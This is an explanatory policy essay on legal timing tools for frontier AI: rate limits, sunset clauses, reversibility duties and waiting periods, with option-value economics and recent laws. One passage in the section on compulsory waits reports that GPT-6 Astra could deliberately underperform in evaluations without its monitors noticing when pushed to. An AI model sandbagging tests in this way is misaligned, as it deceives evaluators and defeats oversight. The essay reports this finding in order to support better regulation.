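# Rate limits, sunset clauses and reversibility requirements for frontier AI deployment

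## What the three tools are and what they act on

Rate limits, sunset clauses and reversibility requirements are legal tools for controlling timing. A rate limit caps how fast something may grow or spread. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A reversibility requirement means a company must be able to undo what it has done. All three are familiar from other fields of law, and versions of them now come up in debates about frontier AI.

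A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Laws usually identify these models by compute, the developer's revenue, or both. Compute is the amount of computing work used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Deployment means putting a model to use, either externally by customers or the public, or internally by the developer's own staff and systems.

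### Laws take years, models take months

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which regulates developers of frontier models, in June 2025. The governor signed it that December, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) gives the act's effective date as 1 January 2027, which is a little over eighteen months after the legislature passed it.

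The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is one measure of how far models move in such a period. It combines a model's scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, into a single number. The research organisation Epoch AI draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and requires at least four scores for each model. It estimates that the top score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It puts the rate for models without that step at 6 points a year. For scale, 20 points separate Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 from OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025. In the month New York passed RAISE, the best model scored about 147.5. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since reached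 166.

The index is less precise than its decimals suggest. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, a score of 162.5, with a 90% confidence interval of 159.3 to 165.8. That interval spans more than five months of progress at the current rate, so a regulator could not confidently use the index to measure change over a single quarter. A single score also hides differences between fields. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. Nor does a high benchmark score establish that a model can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two models that now top the index on actual tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the organisation's standard for an employee.

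METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress in human working time instead. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, in hours of a human expert's work, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. The estimates are based on over a hundred software tasks. METR (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole series, and every 130.8 days since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a third-party page, lists METR's current estimate of the post-2023 doubling time as about 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 104 to 158.

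With a doubling time of *d* days, a delay of *t* days multiplies the horizon by 2^(*t*/*d*). RAISE's eighteen months come to roughly 570 days, so if the trend holds, the horizon grows about twentyfold between the vote and the day the law takes effect. The confidence interval runs from twelvefold to more than fortyfold, and even that may understate the uncertainty. METR writes that its test suite has relatively few tasks left that the newest models cannot do, and Metavert notes that several 2026 models have no measured horizon. Reviewers also judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, and counting those successes inflates the long end of the curve.

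Still, both measures imply that a law drafted for one generation of models takes effect on another. The top-ranked model also changes quickly. GPT-4 topped the ECI for about a year after March 2023, and according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) no model has held the top place as long since.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Speed would matter less if lawmakers knew at the start what rules to write. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why they usually do not, a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. Society can easily change the course of a young technology, but nobody yet knows which effects will need correcting. By the time the effects are clear, firms, customers and infrastructure depend on the technology, and change has become slow and expensive.

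The history of the compute threshold illustrates the difficulty of setting rules early. The Biden administration set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP in 2023, when no model on the market had crossed it. Maldonado recounts in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that xAI's Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025, and that Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold would then cover far more than the handful of systems it was meant for. It could also miss dangerous ones, because developers keep getting the same capability from less training compute. The officials who chose the number had little way of foreseeing either problem.

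Each of the timing tools addresses a different part of the dilemma. A rate limit lengthens the early period, so that more evidence arrives while change is still easy. A reversibility requirement is meant to keep change easy later on. A sunset clause makes the legislature decide again once it knows more, because the rule itself is likely to contain mistakes. All three preserve what economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

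### What each tool does

A **rate limit** is a legal ceiling on how much capability, access or use may increase in a given period. It works like a fishing quota, which caps the tonnes a fleet may land each season. A compulsory wait also counts, such as a ban on a specified use of a new model until a set number of days has passed. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that his company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and that the delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic adopted that wait voluntarily, but it would become a rate limit in the legal sense if a statute imposed it. One known side effect of rate limits is compute overhang. Developers may keep buying chips while a limit holds and could then use all that capacity at once when it ends.

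Under a **reversibility requirement**, a developer must be able to undo a deployment. European food law similarly requires food businesses to record which firms they supply, before anyone falls ill, so that they can pull a contaminated batch from the shelves. AI deployments vary in how much of the deployment and its effects a developer can undo, how quickly and at what cost. A rollback replaces the deployed model with an earlier version. Withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall retrieves or disables copies that others already have.

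A **sunset clause** ends a law, power or programme on a set date unless the legislature acts. Congress put one in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies share information about computer threats. A draft federal AI bill would extend that Act through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A review clause is weaker because it only requires someone to re-examine the law by a set date, and the law stays in force unless somebody changes it.

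Rate limits and reversibility requirements apply to developers, while a sunset clause applies to the rule it is attached to. A developer can be fined for breaking a rate limit, but nobody can break a sunset clause and no inspector needs to enforce it, because the rule expires unless the legislature acts. The effect depends on the rule. The expiry of a rate limit frees developers from it, but the expiry of preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same matter, exposes them to state regulation again. The same draft bill would bar state laws on AI development for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator who opposes a three-year bar in another federal proposal, considers that too long: "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

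There is also a hybrid, a permission to deploy that expires. A regulator would let a developer offer a model for, say, a year, after which the developer must apply again or stop. Only the permission expires, whereas a sunset clause would end the law behind it. If the regulator does nothing when the permission expires, the developer must stop, but if the legislature does nothing when a rate limit reaches its sunset, the developer may go ahead.

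### One model, from training to release

A rule that suits one stage of a model's life may be useless at the next. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, has passed through the stages of training, internal use and hosted access.

During training, a model has almost no effect outside the developer's own operation. A rate limit at this stage could cap the compute for one run, cap the yearly growth in compute, or require a pause before any run larger than the last. There is little to reverse yet, but a reversibility requirement could oblige the developer to keep the previous model in working order so that a later rollback is possible.

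Developers can start using a model internally well before they release it. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which draws on OpenAI's safety documentation, OpenAI used GPT-6.2 Astra in its own work under various controls, and it was the first of the company's released models to be rated "High" for AI self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems developing more capable successors, and it is "full" when no human takes part. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company has not reached that point but is well on the way, with engineers shipping on average eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Amodei's 14-day wait applies at the internal-use stage. A limit on public release alone would not cover internal use, so a developer could go through several rounds of improvement without releasing anything.

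A company that uses a model internally may be able to swap it for an older one in minutes, but the code the model wrote stays in the company's systems, and the model's successor may already have been trained on its output. A serious reversibility requirement would therefore have to make companies record what the model changed.

Hosted access means the model runs on servers controlled by the developer or a cloud partner, and customers send it requests. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached customers this way on 17 November 2026. Hosted access gives rate limits the most to act on, since the developer can count customers and requests and decide who gets in. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI already restricts a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved security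 customers. Withdrawal and rollback are also easiest under hosted access, because the developer still holds the only copies. They end future use but don't undo past effects. If a model has helped someone find a flaw in widely used software, that person still knows about the flaw after the model is switched off.

Some developers go further and make an open-weight release, which lets anyone download and run the model's weights (its numerical parameters). Baidu published the weights of a new model in late 2026, PYMNTS reports. After publication, a developer cannot shut the model down or recall the files from other people's computers. A rate limit therefore has to act beforehand, for example by requiring some months of hosted access first, and a strict reversibility requirement would amount to a ban on publishing. Other people can also derive smaller models from the original, and Maldonado points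 out that these inherit much of its behaviour at a fraction of the cost.

A sunset clause is tied to a date rather than to any of these stages. The date can fall anywhere among them, and developers can plan around it. For example, a company that finishes training in the last month of a waiting-period law may prefer to hold the model back until the law lapses.

### Frontier AI laws in December 2026

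The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 already bind frontier developers. The EU's safety duties start at 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and Kodama and Chen give August 2026 as the start of enforcement. SB 53 starts at 10^26 FLOP and reserves its stricter duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. (CSIS says SB 53 would apply only from January 2027, but Kodama and Chen describe its duties as binding in January 2026.) New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has enacted SB 315, which makes third-party evaluation compulsory. None of the duties that CSIS and Kodama and Chen describe is a true rate limit. The main duties the laws share are a published safety framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation, and a developer that meets them may still release models as often as it likes. The closest thing to a rate limit is a recommendation in the EU's Code of Practice,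 which explains how developers can comply with the Act, that evaluators get at least twenty business days with a model before release. The recommendation is meant to give evaluators enough time, and a developer can run its own final tests during the same period. Duties to undo a release are almost as rare. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully. CSIS finds no such duty in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York, though the EU can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

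Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the two authors of the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, is revising it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would override only state laws that are less strict, and would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. Those duties would give the government more information about how fast AI systems are improving their successors, but would not cap that speed.

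## When waiting, or being able to undo, is worth its cost

Making everyone wait for a new model has drawbacks, and so does keeping a deployment reversible. Economists first worked out when such drawbacks are worth accepting in arguments about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered an authority that must either keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging, without knowing how much either use will be worth. The authority can still log later if it keeps the forest, but once it logs, it can't act on what it learns afterwards. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the authority should reduce its estimate of the expected benefits of logging to account for losing the option to keep the forest. The French economist Claude Henry published the same idea that year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*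 and called it the irreversibility effect.

*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) quotes Fisher's later list of the conditions under which this option value exists: the costs and benefits must be uncertain, time must be likely to reduce the uncertainty, and at least one of the alternatives must be irreversible. If nobody will know more next year, waiting a year only postpones the same uncertain decision. An authority also has much less reason to wait if it can reverse its decision without loss.

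Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the argument to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They count the lost chance to wait for news about demand as part of the cost of building a factory that the firm cannot resell. A project can therefore have a positive expected value and still be worth postponing. An ordinary expected-value comparison misses this because it compares building now with never building and leaves out building later with better information.

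### A two-period example

Suppose a finished model is safe with probability 0.9 and harmful with probability 0.1. In each period of use, a safe model benefits society by 10 and a harmful one harms it by 60. There are two equally weighted periods, and an unused model is worth 0. One period of use is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3 on average.

| Decision | First period | Second period | Total |
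|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, irreversibly | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Wait one period while tests reveal the truth | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Deploy now, fully reversibly | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Deploy now, with a fraction *r* of the later harm reversible | 3 | 9 − 6(1 − *r*) | 12 − 6(1 − *r*) |
| Wait one period when only use reveals the truth | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Deploying at once has an expected value of 6, so the ordinary comparison with not deploying favors it. Waiting is better still, with an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9 in the second period, because a harmful model never reaches anyone. Waiting gives up the 3 expected from the first period, but the test result adds 6 to the second, raising it from 3 to 9, for a net gain of 3. An authority that has already deployed irreversibly gains nothing from the same result.

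Reversible deployment does best because society can use the model in the first period and has the evidence by the end of it. If the model is bad, society still suffers the first period's harm, since withdrawal prevents only the second period's. Few deployments are fully reversible, so the comparison depends on *r*, the share of the later harm that the developer can undo. Deploying now is better than waiting only when *r* exceeds 0.5.

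In the last row, the authority waits and nobody learns anything. It then faces the same odds as before and has lost a period, so this is the worst choice in the table. Legislators could easily cause this by writing a waiting period into law without requiring any testing during it.

If the chance of harm is below 1 in 13 (7.7%), immediate deployment beats waiting even when it is irreversible. Above 1 in 7 (14.3%), immediate irreversible deployment loses on average, so it is ruled out even without considering option value. Option value therefore changes the decision only between those two figures, and regulators would rarely know the probability that precisely. The decision also depends on the quality of the tests. If they never fail a safe model but miss some harmful ones, waiting beats irreversible deployment only when they catch more than half of the harmful models.

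### If time reveals the harm

In the table's second row, the evidence arrives whether or not anyone uses the model. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes the same assumption about an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capability, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. The paper gives secondary schools as a possible example of this lock-in, since they may be unable to give up language models even if these prove bad for learning. The estimated chance of a disaster falls with each year that passes without one, at the same rate whether one sector or every sector has adopted the technology.

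A sector should switch once the extra output outweighs the expected loss. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, the condition is:

*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1)*N*/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

*N* and *O* are a sector's output with the new and the old technology, *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ are their growth rates, and *ρ* is the rate at which society discounts the future. The damage *δ* is a multiple of the sector's output with the new technology. The product *μλη* is the yearly chance that a disaster arrives and leaves the sector stuck, where *μ* is the current belief that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and *η* is the chance that a sector cannot switch back. The bracket is a stuck sector's total loss from then on, which is the output it would have had from the old technology plus any damage beyond the new technology's continuing output.

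As years pass without a disaster, *μ* falls and the gap between *N* and *O* widens, so every sector eventually adopts the new technology, starting with the least dangerous. Adoption is slow at first and speeds up once a disaster has become unlikely. When potential damage is large, faster improvement in the new technology generally calls for slower adoption. Damage grows with capability, so a faster-growing technology does more harm if it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the total benefit in the far future, where a few years' delay hardly affects it. Where damage is smaller than the sector's output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

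Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% chance of disaster, an average of 20 years until it arrives, a 50% chance of being stuck, and damage of one to five times output. The old technology grows at 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it grows at 2.6% and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. With the same values, their condition implies that the first sectors switch after about 18 years in the slower case and about 9 in the faster one, so faster growth makes adoption start earlier but finish later.

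These decades are a poor guide to how long to hold back a frontier model, because they follow from how slowly people learn in the illustration. One year without a disaster lowers the estimated risk from 20% to 19.2%. Anthropic's 14-day wait would lower it only to 19.97%. A two-week wait is worthwhile only if people use it to run tests that reveal far more than the absence of a disaster would.

The model more firmly supports the claim that developers left to themselves would move too fast, because a firm counts only the damage it bears. In the two-period example, a developer that bears less than 45 of the 60 units of harm does better by deploying irreversibly at once, although society would do better if the developer waited.

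A tax on use could correct this if the government set a separate rate for each sector, equal to the expected damage that the sector's firms ignore. A single tax for all sectors would slow adoption without changing its order, so sectors where the technology is profitable for firms but dangerous for everyone else would still adopt it early. Acemoglu and Lensman give AI-made disinformation on social media as an example. They therefore also consider banning the technology until a set date in only the most dangerous sectors. They prove that some ban of this kind is better than no regulation, and find that combining it with a tax is better still. Such a ban is a waiting period for selected uses, and to write one, a regulator needs at least a rough idea of where the worst damage would occur.

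### If only use reveals the harm

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) replied to Acemoglu and Lensman by changing the assumption about learning. In his two-period model, evidence of harm comes only from use, and more use produces more evidence. If a harmful technology reaches 30% of its possible scale in the first period, there is a 30% chance of discovering the harm before the second.

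When society can scale the technology back afterwards, learning becomes a reason to hurry. With the payoffs of the two-period example and no learning at all, deployment is worthwhile up to a 14.3% chance of harm. With Gans's kind of learning and full reversibility, it is worthwhile up to 25%, because a loss in the first period buys the knowledge needed to stop. (Gans's manuscript has a sign error in the formula for this limit. The 25% comes from the payoffs he states just before it.)

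In Gans's model, irreversibility makes the effect of learning depend on how risky the technology looks at the outset. Learning favors a smaller first deployment when the risk looks low, but it can justify some deployment when the risk would otherwise look too high. At a 10% chance of harm, full deployment is worth 6, but the best choice is to deploy to 75% of full scale in the first period, which limits irreversible damage and is worth 6.4. At a 16% chance of harm, nobody should deploy at all without learning. With learning, deploying to 44% of full scale is worth about 0.6, because seeing no harm at that scale would be reassuring enough to justify going further.

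Those gains are small, mainly because Gans ties the chance of detection so closely to scale. A popular AI service may have so many users that a small fraction of them would expose most problems. Suppose a release to a tenth of users is enough to reveal whether the model is safe. Deploying irreversibly to that tenth, and to everyone else only if the model proves safe, is worth 8.7 in the two-period example. Waiting for a perfect test is worth only slightly more, at 9, and the small release needs no test. Some harms appear only at scale, such as a change in how a whole industry hires, and a small release would miss them.

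In the newspaper-style essay *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) similarly favoured more small-scale experiments over a pause, so that people find potential harms while they can still limit the damage. The version of the paper that Gans (2025) published in *Economic Policy* keeps the conclusion that learning by use generally favours faster adoption, and more strongly when adoption may be reversible.

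Whether we learn more about a harm from testing a product or from releasing it depends on the harm. Gans points out that laboratory tests are informative when a product behaves the same way in use, and that regulators already rely on such tests for drugs and building materials. Testing works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial and still alter how people behave once everyone has it. Generative AI might discourage students at first and later give them better ways to learn. A compulsory wait is therefore easier to defend for some AI risks than for others. Testers can try to find out before release whether a model can break into computer systems, but they have no comparable way to learn how millions of people will come to depend on it.

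Preparing for harm can also make waiting unnecessary. If better defences cut the harm in the two-period example from 60 to below 45, immediate deployment is better than waiting, even when it is irreversible. Gans finds a related effect in his model. When adoption is reversible, the less damage a harmful technology can do, the less society gains from hurrying adoption to find out about it.

### A cap that moves with the evidence

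Regulators of frontier AI learn from both tests and use. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning together. In each period a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. Scaling up produces evidence about whether the technology is beneficial or harmful, and so does the passage of time. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing to gamble, because it bears only part of the losses or gets an outsized share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know how much more the firm knows or how far the firm's interests differ from society's.

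Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology itself, given the evidence it has, and sets the cap at that level. A firm pays nothing at or below the cap and faces a prohibitive penalty above it. The cap can rise quickly after good news and stay where it is after bad news.

They prove that no other policy offers society a better guaranteed outcome across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences it might have. The proof is long, but its idea is fairly simple. If the firm knows nothing extra, the regulator can do no better than choose the path itself, and the cap achieves that result. If the firm knows more and stops short of the cap, it has either seen bad news or wants to allow for the chance of it. Since the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, any danger that makes the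 firm hold back would also make society want it to. The regulator therefore benefits from the firm's private knowledge without having to get the firm to reveal it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator never has good reason to abandon. Under the other policies, such as a cap combined with certain taxes below it, the regulator may later have good reason to change the rules, and a firm that expects this can adjust its behaviour to influence the new ones. This matters in politics because officials may break a promise to keep a rule they no longer want.

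The "speed limit" theorem assumes that there is only one firm, so nobody is racing, and that the regulator can observe the level of technology and enforce the cap perfectly. It also assumes that scaling up is completely irreversible. Koh and Sanguanmoo defended the same assumption for research in an earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), by observing that people who have learned to build bombs will always know how. Irreversibility fits published weights and scientific knowledge better than a hosted model, which the developer can withdraw. A law that sets a cap and lets an agency revise it as evidence comes in is closer to what Koh and Sanguanmoo prove optimal than a law with a fixed cap, which the result does not support.

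They left mitigation out of the main model, but their result still holds when people can also use the time to make the technology safer, by writing better rules or doing safety research. Waiting is then useful even if nobody learns anything about the original risk. They do not conclude that governments should already have slowed AI down. With hindsight, they regard the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models as premature, because people have since learned a great deal from continued scaling. They leave open where a limit should lie, who should set it and how to enforce it.

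### Delay is irreversible too

Waiting can also cause irreversible losses, though option-value arguments usually treat it as the choice that keeps every option open. Sunstein points out that in one sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs in one direction. If a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, people get the oil five years later than they otherwise would have. The objection is stronger in medicine. If a regulator holds back an effective treatment for a year, approving it then does not help the patients who have died. The same would apply to delaying an AI model that could have helped researchers find the treatment sooner. A lead lost to a foreign rival may be just as hard to recover.

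Sunstein thinks irreversibility is a useful idea, but he treats it as a matter of degree. People can restore many damaged forests, so the practical question is how much restoration costs. A permanent loss must also be serious to justify precautions. Losing a wisdom tooth, for example, is permanent but doesn't call for a special principle to prevent it.

Precautions can have irreversible effects too. The judge Richard Posner argued that cutting greenhouse-gas emissions early is like buying an option to slow global warming more cheaply later. Sunstein replies that the money spent on the cuts can't be recovered either, and that replacing coal with nuclear power creates other lasting risks. Fisher also recognised that option value could favour early action, to prevent permanent damage, or later action, to avoid permanent spending, and the theory alone is not enough to tell which.

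The two-period example already counts the loss from delay, since waiting permanently gives up the first period's benefits. That loss can easily outweigh the benefit of waiting. If a safe model were worth more than about 13.3 per period instead of 10, immediate irreversible deployment would be better than waiting.

Waiting becomes the better choice more often when harm lasts much longer than the wait. Suppose the model stays in use for ten periods and the tests still take one. Waiting is then worth 81 and immediate irreversible deployment 30, and a safe model would have to be worth more than 66 per period for deploying at once to be better. Reversible deployment would be better than waiting only if the developer could undo more than 94% of the later harm, compared with 50% in the two-period version. So a short wait with informative tests is easy to justify if the possible harm is long-lasting,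 even for a very useful model. The case for waiting is much weaker if the harm would end when the model is withdrawn and the tests take up most of the time before a better model replaces it.

United States environmental law contains a milder response to irreversibility. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, federal agencies must discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a proposed action would involve, and courts have insisted that they do so before making the commitments. The duty is meant to make officials consider what they won't be able to undo, at a point when they can still choose otherwise. It doesn't forbid the action or impose a fixed delay, although Sunstein notes that preparing the required statements can be burdensome and costly.

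Option value does not settle how much weight to give catastrophes. The arithmetic used so far counts a one-in-ten chance of losing 60 the same as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 6,000. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, proposes separate principles for irreversible harm and for catastrophe. He argues that regulators should pay for an option to prevent irreversible harm later when they know little about its size or likelihood, and should take special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. Acemoglu and Lensman's model assumes society is risk-neutral, so it leaves out any special concern about catastrophes. They acknowledge that risk aversion can change the results substantially, citing work by the economist Charles Jones on AI and human extinction. Some losses may not belong on a single numerical scale. Sunstein argues that when people call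 the extinction of a species irreversible, they often mean that the species was unique and that no sum of money is equivalent to it.

Winter and Bullock take the argument for flexibility furthest in *Radical Optionality*, where they hold that the case for radical efforts to keep options open is overwhelmingly strong for anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible. Option theory alone does not establish that much. Sunstein says that whether any option is worth buying depends on its price and what it provides, so a long wait that produces little evidence gives up a lot for little value.

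## Limits on how fast a finished model may reach users

A developer could offer a model to the whole world the day its training ends. A law could slow the release by requiring the developer to wait after notifying the government, admit users in stages, cap total use, or limit each account's use.

### A compulsory wait before release

Under the simplest design, a developer notifies an agency that a model is finished and must then wait a set number of days before releasing it. The legislature would normally fix the number, and it could let the agency shorten the wait after good test results or extend it after bad ones. American merger law works this way. Companies planning a large merger must notify the antitrust agencies and usually wait 30 days, or longer if the agencies request more information. If the agencies do nothing, the companies may merge. The same default for AI would stop an overworked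 agency from blocking a model by neglect, but it would also allow the release of a dangerous model that nobody had time to test.

The closest thing in American AI policy to a limit on release speed is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, though it is not a rate limit in the legal sense. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". The framework sets no minimum, so a developer that offers two days is still within it. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm Fenwick, notes that public release typically follows the partner phase, so the public may wait longer than 30 days.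 The order gives the government no power to object when the period ends, and it rules out any reading that would authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of cyber capability. The secrecy makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to score just under the threshold. It also means a developer has to ask whether its model is covered, and outsiders can't check the answer. A model whose only dangerous capabilities were in biology would not be covered.

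Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier, tougher draft had a 90-day window and that Trump abandoned that draft in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* lists the longer review among his stated concerns, while AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026) attributes his decision to lobbying by Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

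Little has been made public since June, largely because of government secrecy. Late that month, before the framework existed, OpenAI agreed to give the government a preview of its latest models, as Combs (2026) reported in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*. Such episodes help explain why Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, still listed "whether it is truly voluntary" among the open questions at the end of July. The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that the tests measure offensive cyber capability. The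 framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check how long the government has had with any given model, or whether its tests have ever changed a release.

An older testing programme runs alongside the order. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May that all five major American developers had agreed to give the Commerce Department's AI testing centre early access, and that the centre had completed more than 40 assessments. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A House draft bill from June would raise the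 centre's budget to $100 million, AI Central reports. Without capable testers, a compulsory wait would delay release without anyone learning anything, which is the worst result in the two-period example.

Some tests take even capable testers more than a month to prepare. On 1 December the British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both solved its hardest cyberattack test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the test, and that GPT-6.2 Astra finished it in just over five hours. A 30-day window allows time to run existing tests, but not to build a harder one after a model has beaten them all. AISI saw behaviour in the two models that it had not seen before and called its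 findings "a floor, not a ceiling". British testing is voluntary too, and Mondaq reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI first.

Test results also depend on the model showing what it can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing when researchers pushed it to evade them. OpenAI did not find that Astra does this unprompted, and rated it less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions overall. Still, a regulator that shortens a wait after reassuring test scores would want some evidence that the model had not deliberately underperformed.

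A developer could evade a waiting period by notifying the agency early, handing over an unfinished version, and training it further during the wait. The law could restart the waiting period whenever the model changes, but then it would have to distinguish a minor repair from a new model. A developer could also release the model early to a large number of partners and call it a "preview". Internal use, including AI research, needs a separate limit, since OpenAI rolled Astra out to its own staff weeks before the launch.

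In the United States, a compulsory wait would probably require an Act of Congress. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine schemes in which the government must approve a model before its developer publishes the weights or opens an API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model. They conclude that free-speech law likely protects the algorithms but not the weights, and that courts would likely permit such a scheme as an administrative prior restraint, a licensing requirement with procedural safeguards. They expect slow agency rulemaking to be a bigger problem. They also advise lawmakers to specify what a developer becomes entitled to and when, which is easy if the wait ends on a fixed day.

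### Staged access

Staged access limits the number of users rather than setting a waiting period in days. A developer first releases the model to a small group, and may expand access only if the results from that group are good enough. A statute could set the size of each group and the required results, or leave both to an agency.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it worried that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text. It published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Each release made the model's weights public, so OpenAI could not have taken it back. Two recent graduates of Brown University published their own replica of the full model in August, three months before OpenAI released the original.

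OpenAI staged access to GPT-6 Astra by user and by function. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber functions. Fortune (2026) identifies the group as the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

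The general release began on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Astra went first to a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme, and most paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were to follow "in the coming days". Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) quotes the same timetable from the launch announcement. Ordinary customers got a model trained to refuse disallowed cyber requests. Customers who defend computer systems were to get more of the advanced functions later, through the Daybreak Blue programme.

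OpenAI thus widened general access on a timetable it had announced before the first organisations reported anything. A gap of a few days can reveal an outage or a glaring fault, but little else. The staging by function comes closer to the design in this section, because OpenAI told Fortune that it would watch how Astra performed among the testers and widen access once it was confident of "the right calibration". Because OpenAI alone decides when that is, a statute would have to replace the phrase with a measure an outsider could check, such as a maximum number of serious incidents per million tasks, and specify who counts them.

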